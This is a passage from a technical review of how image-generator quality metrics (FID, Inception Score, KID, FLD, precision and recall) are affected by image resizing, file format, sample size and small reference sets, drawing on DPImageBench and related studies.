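The 28-to-32 comparison therefore does not prove that Inception-v3 misjudges small digits. To test that, researchers would have to score the same set of synthetic digits both ways. The comparison does show that an FID near 100 is compatible with legible, useful digits, and that a seemingly minor choice of image size can change a generator's rank. If the other generators kept their 28×28 scores, DP-LoRA and DP-LDM would rise from eleventh and twelfth place to fifth and sixth with their 32×32 scores.

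### Resizing code and file formats

Some researchers do not enlarge digits to 299×299. Asokan and Seelamantula (2020), in *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn*, enlarged MNIST and FashionMNIST images to 80×80 because their version of Inception-v3 accepts images of 76×76 or larger, and then copied the channel. At 80×80, a stroke is about a quarter as wide as at 299×299, and the network's final grid of features shrinks from 8 by 8 to a single position. Their FIDs are therefore on a different scale from those of DPImageBench, although both papers call them FIDs on MNIST.

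The interpolation rule also matters. For a point at a straight edge, a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (255), copying the nearest pixel gives 0, bilinear interpolation gives 64, and a common form of bicubic interpolation gives 52. If the real and synthetic digits are resized with different rules, the resizing itself makes their edges differ.

Parmar and colleagues measured how much such differences can matter when software shrinks images. Each pixel of a shrunken image should be an average over an area that grows with the shrinkage. At a factor of four, a correct bilinear filter combines eight original pixels in each direction, but the standard FID software for PyTorch and TensorFlow used a fixed-width filter that combines only two. Most of the original pixels then have no effect on the result, and thin lines break up or turn jagged, which is called aliasing.

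They shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with one correct method, bicubic resizing in the Python library PIL, and used the result as the reference set. They then compared it with the same photographs shrunk by other methods, where the FID should be zero, and with faces from StyleGAN2. In the last column, both the real and the StyleGAN2 faces went through the method named in the row:

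| Method | Same real faces | StyleGAN2 faces | StyleGAN2, same method for both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Shrinking the real and generated images with different methods can more than double StyleGAN2's FID. Shrinking both with a poor method slightly improves the FID, probably because aliasing destroys some of the detail in which the two sets differ.

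These figures do not apply directly to MNIST, because enlarging an image does not cause this kind of aliasing. They are more relevant to CelebA, which Gong and colleagues shrank from 128 to 32 pixels before training. Parmar and colleagues shrank faces by the same factor, from 1,024 to 256 pixels, and trained StyleGAN2 on them. The average FID was 6.21 with correct resizing, 5.13 with PyTorch's method and 4.82 with nearest-neighbor resizing. The generator's design was the same each time, so the aliased faces were apparently easier to imitate.

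File format can affect scores more than resizing does. Parmar and colleagues saved 256×256 face photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, the default in PIL. The compressed photographs looked the same as the originals but had an FID of about 21 against them. The effect was stronger at 256 pixels than at 512 because more of the compression artefacts remained after the later resizing. It may well be stronger still at 32 pixels.

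Compression can even improve a score. When StyleGAN2 was trained on JPEG photographs of churches, compressing its output lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48. The generator had not fully reproduced the compression artefacts in its training images, and compressing its output added some of the missing ones.

### The Inception Score when no class fits

The Inception Score has a further problem with digits, because no ImageNet class fits them. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) concludes that the score cannot be used for a generator trained on MNIST.

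The Inception Score can favor a generator that leaves out most of the digits. As a simplified example, suppose the network is certain that every one and every seven is a matchstick and that all other digits are hooks, both of which are ImageNet classes. A perfect generator makes all ten digits equally often, so the average prediction is 20% matchstick and 80% hook, and the Inception Score is 1.65. A generator that makes only ones and zeros, in equal numbers, scores 2, the maximum for two classes, even though it never makes the other eight digits.

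*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) found that the real CIFAR-10 images are spread very unevenly across ImageNet's classes, so a generator can raise its Inception Score by spreading its images more evenly than the real ones.

On MNIST, the thirteen generators in DPImageBench have Inception Scores between 1.85 and 2.87. A score of 10 would mean that the Inception network assigned the digits with high confidence to ten equally common classes. Scores this low mean that its predictions vary about as much as if it were using only two or three classes.

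The benchmark's tables do not include the Inception Score of the real digits, so the estimate of about 2.1 is unconfirmed. Gong and colleagues could check the estimate by running the real digits through the same code.

### Faces at three sizes

Most of DPImageBench uses images of 32×32 pixels or smaller, but Gong and colleagues also trained the generators on CelebA faces at 64×64 and 128×128. Each cell gives the FID, followed by the accuracy of a classifier that learned from the synthetic faces to tell men from women:

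| Generator | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-Diffusion | 8.1 (94.0%) | 91.7 (92.7%) | 121.1 (74.1%) |
| PrivImage | 11.3 (92.0%) | 23.6 (91.3%) | 106.3 (61.2%) |
| PE | 22.0 (74.2%) | 26.8 (70.2%) | 59.4 (68.9%) |
| DP-LDM | 40.4 (92.4%) | 110.7 (90.2%) | 156.1 (83.6%) |
| GS-WGAN | 290.0 (61.5%) | 433.6 (61.8%) | 383.2 (61.4%) |
| Average of all thirteen | 87.5 (84.0%) | 188.4 (76.6%) | 218.4 (65.6%) |

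Gong and colleagues conclude that private generators still struggle with larger images. The fall in accuracy supports this conclusion, which makes sense because larger images take more training and the noise that protects privacy disrupts that training. But the rise in FID does not measure how much worse the generators became, because the test changed as well.

At 32×32, each pixel represents a block of 16 pixels in the 128×128 original. The real faces no longer show strands of hair or skin texture, so a generator isn't penalized for leaving them out. At 128×128, the real faces contain this detail, and the software enlarges them only 2.3 instead of 9.3 times before the network processes them. An FID of 8.1 at 32×32 and one of 121.1 at 128×128 are therefore distances from two different reference sets.

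The table shows signs of this. Between 32×32 and 64×64, PDP-Diffusion's FID rises elevenfold while its accuracy falls by only 1.3 points. Between 64×64 and 128×128, the FIDs of four weak generators (DP-MERF, DP-NTK, GS-WGAN and DP-GAN) improve even though their accuracies all fall.

The FID ranking can change with image size and disagree with accuracy. PE ranks third by FID at 32×32 and first at 128×128, where it uses a different pretrained model. PrivImage ranks second at 128×128, ahead of DP-LDM, but its accuracy is 61.2%, compared with 83.6% for DP-LDM, and is probably no better than always giving the more common answer.

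Researchers who want to compare generators with different image sizes could shrink all the images to the smallest size, using the same code, and score them against one reference set. Shrinking would remove fine detail, but the FIDs would be on the same scale.

### What FID can still detect in digits

None of this makes FID useless on MNIST. A feature does not need to represent sevens to have a different average when the sevens are missing or badly drawn. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested this kind of sensitivity by removing classes from sets of real images, and FID responded strongly. They also compared seven kinds of GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older type of generator known for blurry images. After choosing the best settings for each, they trained it 50 times and averaged the FIDs, using 10,000 images from each generator. These are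 some of their results:

| Image source | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 1.25 | 2.60 | 5.19 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 |

On all three datasets, the real images have by far the lowest FID and the VAE the highest. FID therefore separates real digits from good synthetic digits, and good synthetic digits from poor ones, even though Inception-v3 was not trained to recognize digits. The DPImageBench results broadly support this, since FID ranks the MNIST generators in much the same order as precision and FLD do, although precision and FLD also use Inception-v3.

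Small differences in FID are less reliable. On MNIST, the average FIDs of WGAN and NS GAN differ by 0.1, but repeated training of either model gives FIDs with a standard deviation of 0.4 or 0.5. The scale of FID also varies by dataset. An FID of about 5 matches the value for real photographs on CIFAR-10 but is four times the value for real digits on MNIST.

In defence of Inception-v3, Lucic and colleagues add that FIDs on CelebA kept nearly the same order when they replaced it with VGG, with a rank correlation of 0.9. But VGG was also trained on ImageNet, so both networks could miss the same image features. Lucic and colleagues left open whether a network trained on a different task would produce a similar order.

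### Classifiers trained on the dataset itself

The obvious remedy is to replace Inception-v3 with a network trained on the kind of images being scored. Barratt and Sharma recommend this for the Inception Score, and several papers on digits do it. *Near-Term Quantum-Classical Associative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes Inception-v3 as suitable only for colour images and uses a four-layer network that classifies 99% of MNIST digits correctly. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) scores differentially private generators with a classifier trained on MNIST.

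The formula stays the same, but the score now runs from 1 to 10 and is easy to interpret. With a classifier that recognises every digit with certainty, the perfect generator in the earlier example would score 10, and the generator that makes only ones and zeros would score 2.

Scores from different papers are no longer comparable when each group trains its own classifier. Even if all the classifiers are accurate, the score depends on how confident they are. Suppose two classifiers label every real digit correctly, but one gives the right class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.9, and both divide the rest equally among the nine wrong classes. The real digits then score 9.25 with the first classifier and 5.80 with the second. A generator's reported score of 7 would therefore be well below the score for real digits if it came from the first classifier, but above it if it came from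 the second.

Researchers also have to invent classes for images that have no natural ones. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) picks four of CelebA's 40 labels (male, black hair, smiling and young) and treats their 16 combinations as classes. A generator that never produced glasses or hats would not score lower under this scheme, and a different choice of four labels could change the ranking.

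A digit classifier also has to assign every image to one of ten digits, even if the image is not a digit. It can classify a crude seven with high confidence because it was trained to label digits correctly, not to judge whether the handwriting is realistic. A high score therefore shows that the digits are legible and evenly distributed across the ten classes, which is closer to usefulness than to fidelity.

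A classifier's internal features can also replace those of Inception-v3 in FID. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) recommends moving away from ImageNet features because they capture little of the fine variation among faces or bedrooms. But features from a digit classifier also miss detail, since a network trained to read everyone's handwriting learns to ignore much of what distinguishes one person's from another's. Medical encoders show that training on the right kind of image does not guarantee a better ranking. The distances would also be on a new scale, so they could not be compared with any published FID.

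The case for replacing Inception-v3 is weaker for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) recommends using a classifier trained on the dataset being evaluated, but found that on CIFAR-10 the ordinary Inception Score was fairly consistent with its own score, which uses a CIFAR-10 classifier. CIFAR-10's small colour photographs of animals and vehicles are at least related to the images Inception-v3 was trained on.

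Inception-v3 still has the advantage that everyone can download the same network, as Gong and colleagues did from a public software page. A digit classifier could have the same advantage if researchers agreed on one and published its weights, the exact steps for preparing the images, and the scores of the real digits. Until then, a paper on MNIST can report a score from a digit classifier next to the usual FID and state the image size and resizing method for both.

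## How the number of images changes the scores

The five scores also depend on how many images researchers compare, even when the feature extractor and image size stay the same. Researchers normally calculate FID by putting the means and covariances of a finite sample straight into the formula. This plug-in estimate is too high on average.

### Why a finite sample raises FID

If a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, and a perfect generator matches that distribution, a sample of *n* generated images will still have a mean slightly different from 0 and a standard deviation slightly different from 1. FID squares both errors, so they cannot cancel out. The squared error averages 1/*n* for the mean and about 1/(2*n*) for the standard deviation, so the expected FID is about 1.5/*n* instead of zero. With 10,000 images, that is only 0.00015.

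Inception-v3 has 2,048 features, which form about 2.1 million pairs, and the covariance records how each pair varies together. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, chance correlations in a sample of *n* images still add about 1/(2*n*) to FID for each pair. With 10,000 images, the individual features add 0.3 and the pairs add 104.8, so a perfect generator would have an FID of about 105.

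Real Inception features have less spread than this, and many of them vary together, so the actual bias is smaller, but it does not disappear. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* shows that, for Gaussian features and an exactly known reference distribution, the expected error of the plug-in estimate is a sum of nonnegative terms.

A further problem with very small samples is that *n* images can show spread in at most *n* − 1 directions, just as two points in a plane show spread only along the line that joins them. With fewer than 2,049 images, the 2,048-dimensional covariance matrix is therefore singular, meaning that the sample has no spread in some directions. A set of 1,000 images leaves at least 1,049 such directions, and FID treats each of them as a complete lack of variety.

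FID hardly changes when the measurement is repeated, so repetition does not reveal the bias. Lucic and colleagues drew 10,000 real training images 50 times and computed the FID of each sample against 10,000 real test images. On CelebA, the average FID was 2.27, although both sets came from the same source. They concluded that FID has "high bias, but small variance", and suggested that estimating the full covariance may do more harm than good.

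### How sample size can reverse a ranking

When *n* is much larger than the number of features, the expected score follows a simple pattern:

expected FID = true FID + *a*/*n* + smaller terms

The constant *a* depends on the generator and the reference set. Vashist and colleagues measured FIDs for 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real ImageNet images, and their scores fit this pattern well. Multiplying each score by its number of images gives 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500, so *a* is about 42,000 and the true FID is close to zero.

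The table shows what can happen when *a* differs between generators. Model A has a true FID of 10 and *a* = 100,000, while model B has a true FID of 12 and *a* = 40,000:

| Number of images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| 30,000 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50,000 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 12.0 |

Model A is better than model B, but B scores four points better when researchers use 10,000 images. Averaging the scores from many samples of that size would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

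The constant tends to be larger for generators with more varied images, because the covariance of widely spread features is estimated with larger errors. The bias can therefore favour a generator that lacks diversity. In the example with 2,048 independent features, the perfect generator has an expected FID of about 21.02 with 50,000 images. A generator with 0.5% too little spread in every direction has a true FID of 0.05 but an expected score of about 20.97, slightly better than the perfect generator's.

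Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a similar case in 2018. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* reports that FID consistently ranked their 2,048-dimensional Gaussian distributions in the wrong order with 50,000 samples.

These examples prove that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. In the ImageNet experiments described below, FID's bias with 10,000 images averaged 3.59 points across seven modern generators, and the standard deviation between generators was only 0.13. Among generators this similar, the bias could reverse the ranking only of pairs whose true FIDs differed by a few tenths of a point. With 50,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.03.

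DPImageBench uses 60,000 synthetic images for each dataset. Lucic and colleagues' results for real images suggest that a synthetic set of this size adds about 0.1 to FID on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, which is too little to explain most of the gaps between the thirteen generators. The number of reference images introduces a separate error.

### KID, an unbiased alternative

The same 2018 paper by Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Like CMMD, it is a maximum mean discrepancy, but it uses Inception-v3 features and a different measure of similarity:

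k(**x**, **y**) = (**x** · **y** / 2,048 + 1)³

KID never compares an image with itself, and this makes it unbiased.

For example, suppose an image has one feature, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the aim is to estimate the square of the true mean, which is 0. In a sample of two images, the plug-in estimate, which is the squared sample mean, is 1 when the features are equal and 0 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.5. Multiplying the two features together instead gives 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, which averages to the correct value of 0. The plug-in estimate is too high on average because squaring the sample mean also multiplies each feature by itself, and those products are always positive.

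KID therefore has the same expected value at every sample size. A single measurement from a small sample can still be far off, and it can be negative. KID measures a different distance from FID, on a different scale, so it is not a corrected version of FID, although Jiralerspong and colleagues describe it as an unbiased version.

### Extrapolating FID to an unlimited sample

Chong and Forsyth proposed a way to correct FID itself in 2020. Because the main part of the bias is proportional to 1/*n*, doubling the number of images halves it. Two scores are then enough to estimate the FID of an infinitely large sample:

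FID∞ ≈ 2 × FID(2*n*) − FID(*n*)

Model A scores 20 with 10,000 images and 15 with 20,000, so its true FID is 2 × 15 − 20 = 10. Model B scores 16 and 14, so its true FID is 2 × 14 − 16 = 12. The method also works on Vashist and colleagues' real photographs, for which the true value is 0. A straight line through the scores at 10,000 and 30,000 images, plotted against 1/*n*, reaches −0.01 at 1/*n* = 0.

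Subtracting one score from another magnifies random error. If a third of the images go into the smaller sample and the rest into the larger one, the variance is about nine times that of an ordinary FID calculated on all the images. Chong and Forsyth avoid most of this increase by drawing overlapping subsets from a single pool. With 50,000 images, their method calculates FID for 15 subset sizes from 5,000 to 50,000, fits a straight line against 1/*n* and takes the line's value at 1/*n* = 0. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* calculates that this increases the variance by only about a third.

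Extrapolation assumes that the smaller terms are negligible. One simulation in that paper drew 100,000 samples from 5,000-dimensional Gaussians with a true distance of 5. The plug-in estimate averaged 37.9 and FID∞ averaged −9.1, an impossible value for a squared distance. Both estimates varied by less than 0.04 between repetitions, so the errors were almost entirely bias.

### Theory and new estimators from October 2026

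In October 2026, *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* gave the first proof of how many images FID∞ needs for a given accuracy. The proof applies to Gaussian features and assumes that the reference distribution is known exactly and that no direction has a variance above 1. Ignoring constant factors, the plug-in estimate from *n* images with *d* features can have a bias of *d*²/*n*, and its variance is at most *d*/*n* + *d*²/*n*².

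The bias is a greater problem than the random error. With 2,048 features (*d*) and 50,000 images (*n*), the scale of the bias, *d*²/*n*, is 84, while the scale of the random error, the square root of *d*/*n*, is 0.2. The paper also introduces two estimators that reduce the bias further than FID∞ does.

FID-VALE (variance-aware linear extrapolation) extends Chong and Forsyth's method. It fits a curve with higher powers of 1/*n* instead of a straight line, and gives more weight to scores from larger subsets because they are less noisy. The VALE₂ version removes both the 1/*n* and 1/*n*² terms.

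FID-RTD (relative Taylor debiasing) does not extrapolate. It works in four steps:

1. Use some of the images to make a rough estimate of the synthetic set's covariance.
2. Write the distance as that rough estimate's distance plus a series of corrections.
3. Divide the remaining images into separate batches and estimate each correction by combining different batches.
4. Add up the corrections and ignore the tiny ones at the end of the series.

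Using separate batches has the same purpose as leaving out self-comparisons in KID, since errors in independent batches average out when multiplied together.

The table shows how many images each method needs as the number of features grows, if the error is to stay constant:

| Method | Order of the bias | Growth in images needed | Value for *d* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in FID | *d*²/*n* | *d*² | 4.2 million |
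| FID∞ | *d*³/*n*² | *d*^1.5 | 93,000 |
| VALE₂ | *d*⁴/*n*³ | *d*^1.33 | 26,000 |
| RTD | Negligible | *d* | 2,048 |

The last column describes the worst case and leaves out constant factors, so it shows how much the methods differ but not the actual sample sizes. The paper also proves that no method can improve on RTD's growth rate. For an error of at most ε, any method needs at least *d*/(128ε²) images, because with fewer it could not reliably tell apart two Gaussians whose distances from the reference differ by more than 2ε. For 2,048 features and an error of 0.1, this minimum is 1,600 images.

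Real features are not Gaussian, so the researchers also tested the methods on ImageNet generators. They used seven trained networks, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. They generated 550,000 images with each network. The true FID is unknown, so they estimated it from 300,000 of these images using RTD, and divided the other 250,000 into five test blocks. These are the average errors with Inception-v3 features:

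| Number of images | Plug-in FID | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

VALE₂ with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD is the most accurate method at 50,000 images but fails badly at 10,000, where it estimates its rough covariance from only about 6,000 images and its later corrections become unstable. The researchers used RTD to estimate the true FID, but this does not explain its advantage, because RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 when they used FID∞ or the plug-in formula instead.

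They recommend RTD for 50,000 images and VALE₂ for 10,000. Their results support the recommendation of VALE₂ only for Inception-v3, because with DINOv2 and CLIP features, a straight-line version of VALE had less than half VALE₂'s error at 10,000 images. All calculations took two seconds or less, far less time than generating the images.

The bias is large compared with the FIDs of the best generators. The last column below gives the RTD estimate from 300,000 images:

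| Generator | Image size | Published FID | RTD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO/EDM2-S | 64×64 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 64×64 | 1.51 | 1.94 |
| VAR-d30 | 256×256 | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 256×256 | 2.30 | 1.58 |
| DDO/EDM2-L | 512×512 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 512×512 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| VAR-d36 | 512×512 | 2.63 | 1.96 |

Six of the seven published scores are between 0.57 and 0.72 higher than the estimates, close to the bias of 0.63 measured with 50,000 images. About two-thirds of the published FID of DDO/EDM2-S could therefore be bias. The correction does not change the order of the generators at 256×256 or 512×512. The published score for StyleGAN-XL at 64×64 is lower than the estimate, which sample size cannot explain. The settings or image preparation may have differed.

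### The Inception Score

A small sample makes the Inception Score too low on average. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the classifier recognises each with certainty, so the true score is 2. In a sample of two images, both show the same animal half the time, which gives a score of 1, so the average score is 1.5. With four images the average is 1.75. The averages are below 2 because an uneven sample lowers the score, and no sample can be more balanced than an even split.

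This bias depends on the number of classes. If a classifier with *K* classes is certain about every image, the logarithm of the score is too low by about (*K* − 1)/(2*n*). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a perfectly balanced generator, 5,000 images give a score of about 900 instead of 1,000, while 50,000 give about 990. Splitting 50,000 images into ten groups, a practice Barratt and Sharma criticised, produces the larger bias because each group has only 5,000 images. A classifier for the ten MNIST digits would need only about 50 images to have the same relative bias as the ImageNet classifier has with 5,000.

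When the classifier is less certain, its predictions vary less and the bias is smaller. With 60,000 images, as in DPImageBench, the Inception Score should be less than 1% too low if researchers calculate it over the whole set. Sample size therefore explains little of the strange scores on MNIST and EuroSAT.

### Precision and recall

The number of real images affects precision differently from the number of synthetic ones, because only the real images define the region. Using fewer synthetic images adds random error but no bias. For a precision of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.015 with 1,000 synthetic images and 0.002 with 60,000.

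Using fewer real images changes the region. Suppose the real images are points spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and *k* = 3. With 21 points, the spacing is 0.05 and the ball around the last point reaches to 1.15. With 101 points, the spacing is 0.01 and the same ball reaches only to 1.03. A synthetic point at 1.1 therefore counts as faithful with 21 real points but not with 101. To keep the region at 1.15, researchers would have to raise *k* from 3 to 15, roughly in proportion to the number of points, so a value of *k* can be interpreted only if the number of images is also known.

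In high dimensions, the balls shrink more slowly as real images are added. Their typical radius is proportional to (*k*/*N*)^(1/*D*), where *N* is the number of real images and *D* is the number of dimensions over which the images vary. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images reduces the radius by 80% in one dimension, 15% in ten and 2.5% in 64. Collecting more images is therefore an inefficient way to make the region more exact, which fits Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's finding that the number needed grows exponentially with dimension.

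The precision of a perfect generator also stays below 1 as the number of images grows, because the balls and the gaps between them shrink at the same rate. In one dimension with *k* = 1, a new point lies outside the ball around each of its two neighbours half the time and outside both balls a quarter of the time, so the expected precision is about 0.75 for any large sample.

The same reasoning applies to recall, with the real and synthetic sets exchanged. Using fewer synthetic images makes the balls larger, so they can cover real images unlike any the generator produces.

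Unequal set sizes particularly distort coverage, the alternative to recall. With *N* real and *M* synthetic images, a perfect generator misses a given real image with a probability of about (*N*/(*N* + *M*))ᵏ. At *k* = 5, its expected coverage is 0.97 if the sets are equal in size but only 0.60 for 50,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images. Someone who overlooked this would mistake the lower score for a fault in the generator.

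The bias comes from having to estimate the region. Lucic and colleagues avoided this by training generators on pictures of triangles, for which a program can measure how far any image is from the nearest valid triangle. They defined precision as the share of 1,024 generated images within a fixed distance of a valid triangle. Sample size does not bias this share, although the program's occasional failure to find the nearest triangle can. For photographs, no one knows the true region, so researchers have to estimate it from examples.

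### FLD

Jiralerspong and colleagues claim that FLD remains reliable with few held-out images. They calculated FLD, KID and FID with test sets of different sizes and found that FLD and KID stayed roughly constant, while FID was clearly biased. Reliability with few images matters for small datasets and for scoring one class at a time. CIFAR-10, for example, has only 1,000 test images per class.

The formula supports their claim. Once the Gaussian bumps are fixed, FLD depends on the average log-likelihood of the held-out images. An average over 1,000 images has the same expected value as one over 10,000, although its random error is about three times as large. The constant *C* removes part of this error because it uses the same held-out images. If those images happen to be unusual, their likelihood tends to fall under both the generator and the ideal generator.

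FLD does change with the number of synthetic images, because each one adds a bump to the density. A generator that supplies more images leaves fewer gaps between bumps and should get a better FLD, even if its individual images are no better. Rankings by FLD are therefore fair only if every generator supplies the same number. Jiralerspong and colleagues find 10,000 synthetic images sufficient. This saves considerable time compared with the 50,000 that most papers use for FID, which often take hours to generate with a diffusion model.

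### Two studies of small datasets

Saad, Rehmani and O'Reilly (2023), by contrast, found that FID looked uniform across sample sizes. In *Assessing Intra-class Diversity and Quality of Synthetically Generated Images*, they trained a separate GAN for each of several classes of 28×28 images: normal chest X-rays, retinal scans with drusen deposits, and the clothing in FashionMNIST. They calculated FID with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images in a class, always using equal numbers of real and synthetic images. They concluded that a few hundred images are enough.

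This is weak evidence against the bias. The training set has 1,214 normal X-rays, so the sample grew from about 300 to 1,214 images, and the covariance matrix was singular throughout. The researchers show the FIDs only in a chart, where a change of several points could be hard to see if the scores are high.

Saad and colleagues suggest that the small image size or the limited diversity of the synthetic images kept the scores steady. These explanations are more convincing than their conclusion. The bias depends on spread, and images from a single class vary less than a whole dataset. Their samples for one class of clothing ranged from 1,500 to 6,000 images. For FashionMNIST as a whole, the results of Lucic and colleagues imply a bias of about 17 points with 1,500 images in each set and about 4 with 6,000. The change within a single class should be smaller.

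Some published FIDs come from even smaller samples. In *Multi-Attributed and Structured Text-to-Face Synthesis*, Wadhawan, Drall and colleagues (2021) trained two GANs to generate faces from written descriptions. They averaged the FID over ten batches of 200 faces from each GAN, which gave 54.09 for the one trained on detailed descriptions and 67.84 for the one trained on shorter ones. Averaging ten batches reduces the random error but leaves the full bias of a 200-image sample, so these scores cannot be compared with FIDs from 50,000 images. Comparing the two GANs with each other is still informative, since both were scored on the same number of images. If the detailed descriptions led to more varied faces, as Wadhawan and colleagues argue, the bias probably worked against the better-scoring GAN.

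The theory and the ImageNet measurements both indicate that sample size affects FID, so a steady FID on one small dataset does not justify using a few hundred images elsewhere. Readers often cannot check for this problem because many papers omit the sample size. Saad and colleagues list twelve earlier papers that report FID, and five of them do not give the number of images used.

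## Why small benchmarks make reported differences fragile

Researchers can generate as many synthetic images as they want, but a benchmark has a fixed number of real ones. In DPImageBench, EuroSAT has 21,000 training images and 4,000 test images, or about 400 test images for each of its ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and CIFAR-100 has 100.

Medical datasets can be much smaller. *Impact of Synthetic Lesional MR Images in Automated Focal Cortical Dysplasia Detection* (2026) trained one detector for a brain malformation on scans of 35 patients and 35 healthy people, and one of its test sets contained 15 of each. With 30 test cases, changing one answer moves accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. In few-shot image generation, researchers train on 100 images or even ten.

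### Chance errors in the reference set

Suppose a feature has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reference set contains 100 images. The average of those 100 images will typically miss the true mean by about 0.1. Say it is 0.1 too high. Generator A has a mean of 0, generator B has a mean of 0.1, and all the standard deviations are correct. Generator A matches the true mean and standard deviation, but its FID against this reference set is 0.01, while generator B's is 0. Generating more images from each would not correct the order, because the error is in the reference set.

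The error from a small reference set does not show up as scatter between repeated measurements, because all the generators share that set. Researchers can look for it by splitting the set in two and ranking the generators against each half. If two generators swap places, the set is probably too small to rank them reliably.

The typical error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 images than with 100. *Few-shot Image Generation via Adaptation-Aware Kernel Modulation* (2022) found that about 2,600 real images gave an FID close to the one from all 70,000. But it used FID to measure how far apart two kinds of image were, such as a generator's original training images and those it had to adapt to. An error of a point or two matters little for that purpose, though it could reverse the ranking of two good generators.

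### Scoring against the training images

When the reference set consists of training images, a generator can improve its score by producing images close to them. Few-shot benchmarks are an extreme case. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) introduced a benchmark with 100 training images per dataset and calculated FID between 5,000 generated images and the same 100. *Few-shot Image Generation via Information Transfer from the Built Geodesic Surface* (2024) trained on ten images and also used the few-shot set as the reference.

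The features of 100 real images vary in at most 99 of the 2,048 directions of the Inception-v3 feature space, so all of the synthetic images' variance in the remaining directions is added to FID. A generator that repeats each training image 50 times has an FID of practically zero, much better than that of a generator that produces new, realistic and varied images.

Other researchers use a larger reference set when they can. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) trained on 100 to 400 images and compared 5,000 generated images with all available real ones. A larger set reduces the advantage of copying training images but doesn't remove it if the set includes those images. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes that this overlap is common in few-shot work, because researchers draw the training images from the test set. If 100 of 1,000 reference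 images are training images, a generator that has memorised them matches a tenth of the reference set.

The same paper found that choosing the training step with the best FID gave visibly worse images, so it limited the length of training instead. Where only a few real examples existed, *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2020) did not use FID, but showed people a real image next to a generated one and asked them to pick out the generated one.

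The few-shot procedure also compares 5,000 synthetic images with a smaller set of real ones, but this seems to be less of a problem than overlap with the training images, at least for ranking models. *Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation* (2023) compared this procedure with scoring equal numbers of real and synthetic images, using reference sets of 290 sketches and 2,683 pictures of sunglasses. Using 5,000 synthetic images consistently gave lower FIDs but left the models in the same order.

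People also exploit the weakness deliberately. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyses more than 11,000 entries to a public competition with prize money for the best generator. Some participants memorised training images to improve their FID. The organisers had anticipated this and used a modified FID that penalised memorisation. They also found apparently unintentional memorisation, which they called a serious and possibly widespread problem.

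### Repeated tuning against one set

Researchers usually try many settings and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 20 versions of a generator are equally good and their FIDs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of the 20 will on average score about 0.9 points better than a typical version. An equally good competing method tried only once would therefore appear, on average, about 0.9 points worse.

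In their GAN comparison, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and calculated FID every five epochs, or passes through the training data. On MNIST, where training lasted 20 epochs, that comes to about 400 FIDs per model, all against 10,000 test images. They found that a worse model could beat a better one if it had a larger tuning budget, and concluded that comparing models by the lowest FID each has reached is meaningless.

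Averaging over 50 retrainings, as was done for the chosen version of each model, removes an advantage that came from a lucky run, but not one that came from settings that happen to suit those particular 10,000 digits. Only fresh real images can reveal the second kind of advantage, which is probably small with 10,000 images but could be considerable with a few hundred.

Tuning on a separate set of images avoids the problem. For CIFAR-10, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained on 45,000 images and chose settings by the FID against another 5,000. For Camelyon, however, they chose the settings with the lowest FID against the training data, which favours closeness to the training images.

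Gong and colleagues measured a similar effect for classifiers. Several earlier papers on private generators had trained a classifier on synthetic images and kept whichever version did best on the real test set. When Gong and colleagues instead chose the version using separate real images, with noise added for privacy, average accuracy over seven datasets fell by 1.3 points at ε = 1 and 1.1 points at ε = 10. The added noise may explain part of this fall.

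### Variation between training runs
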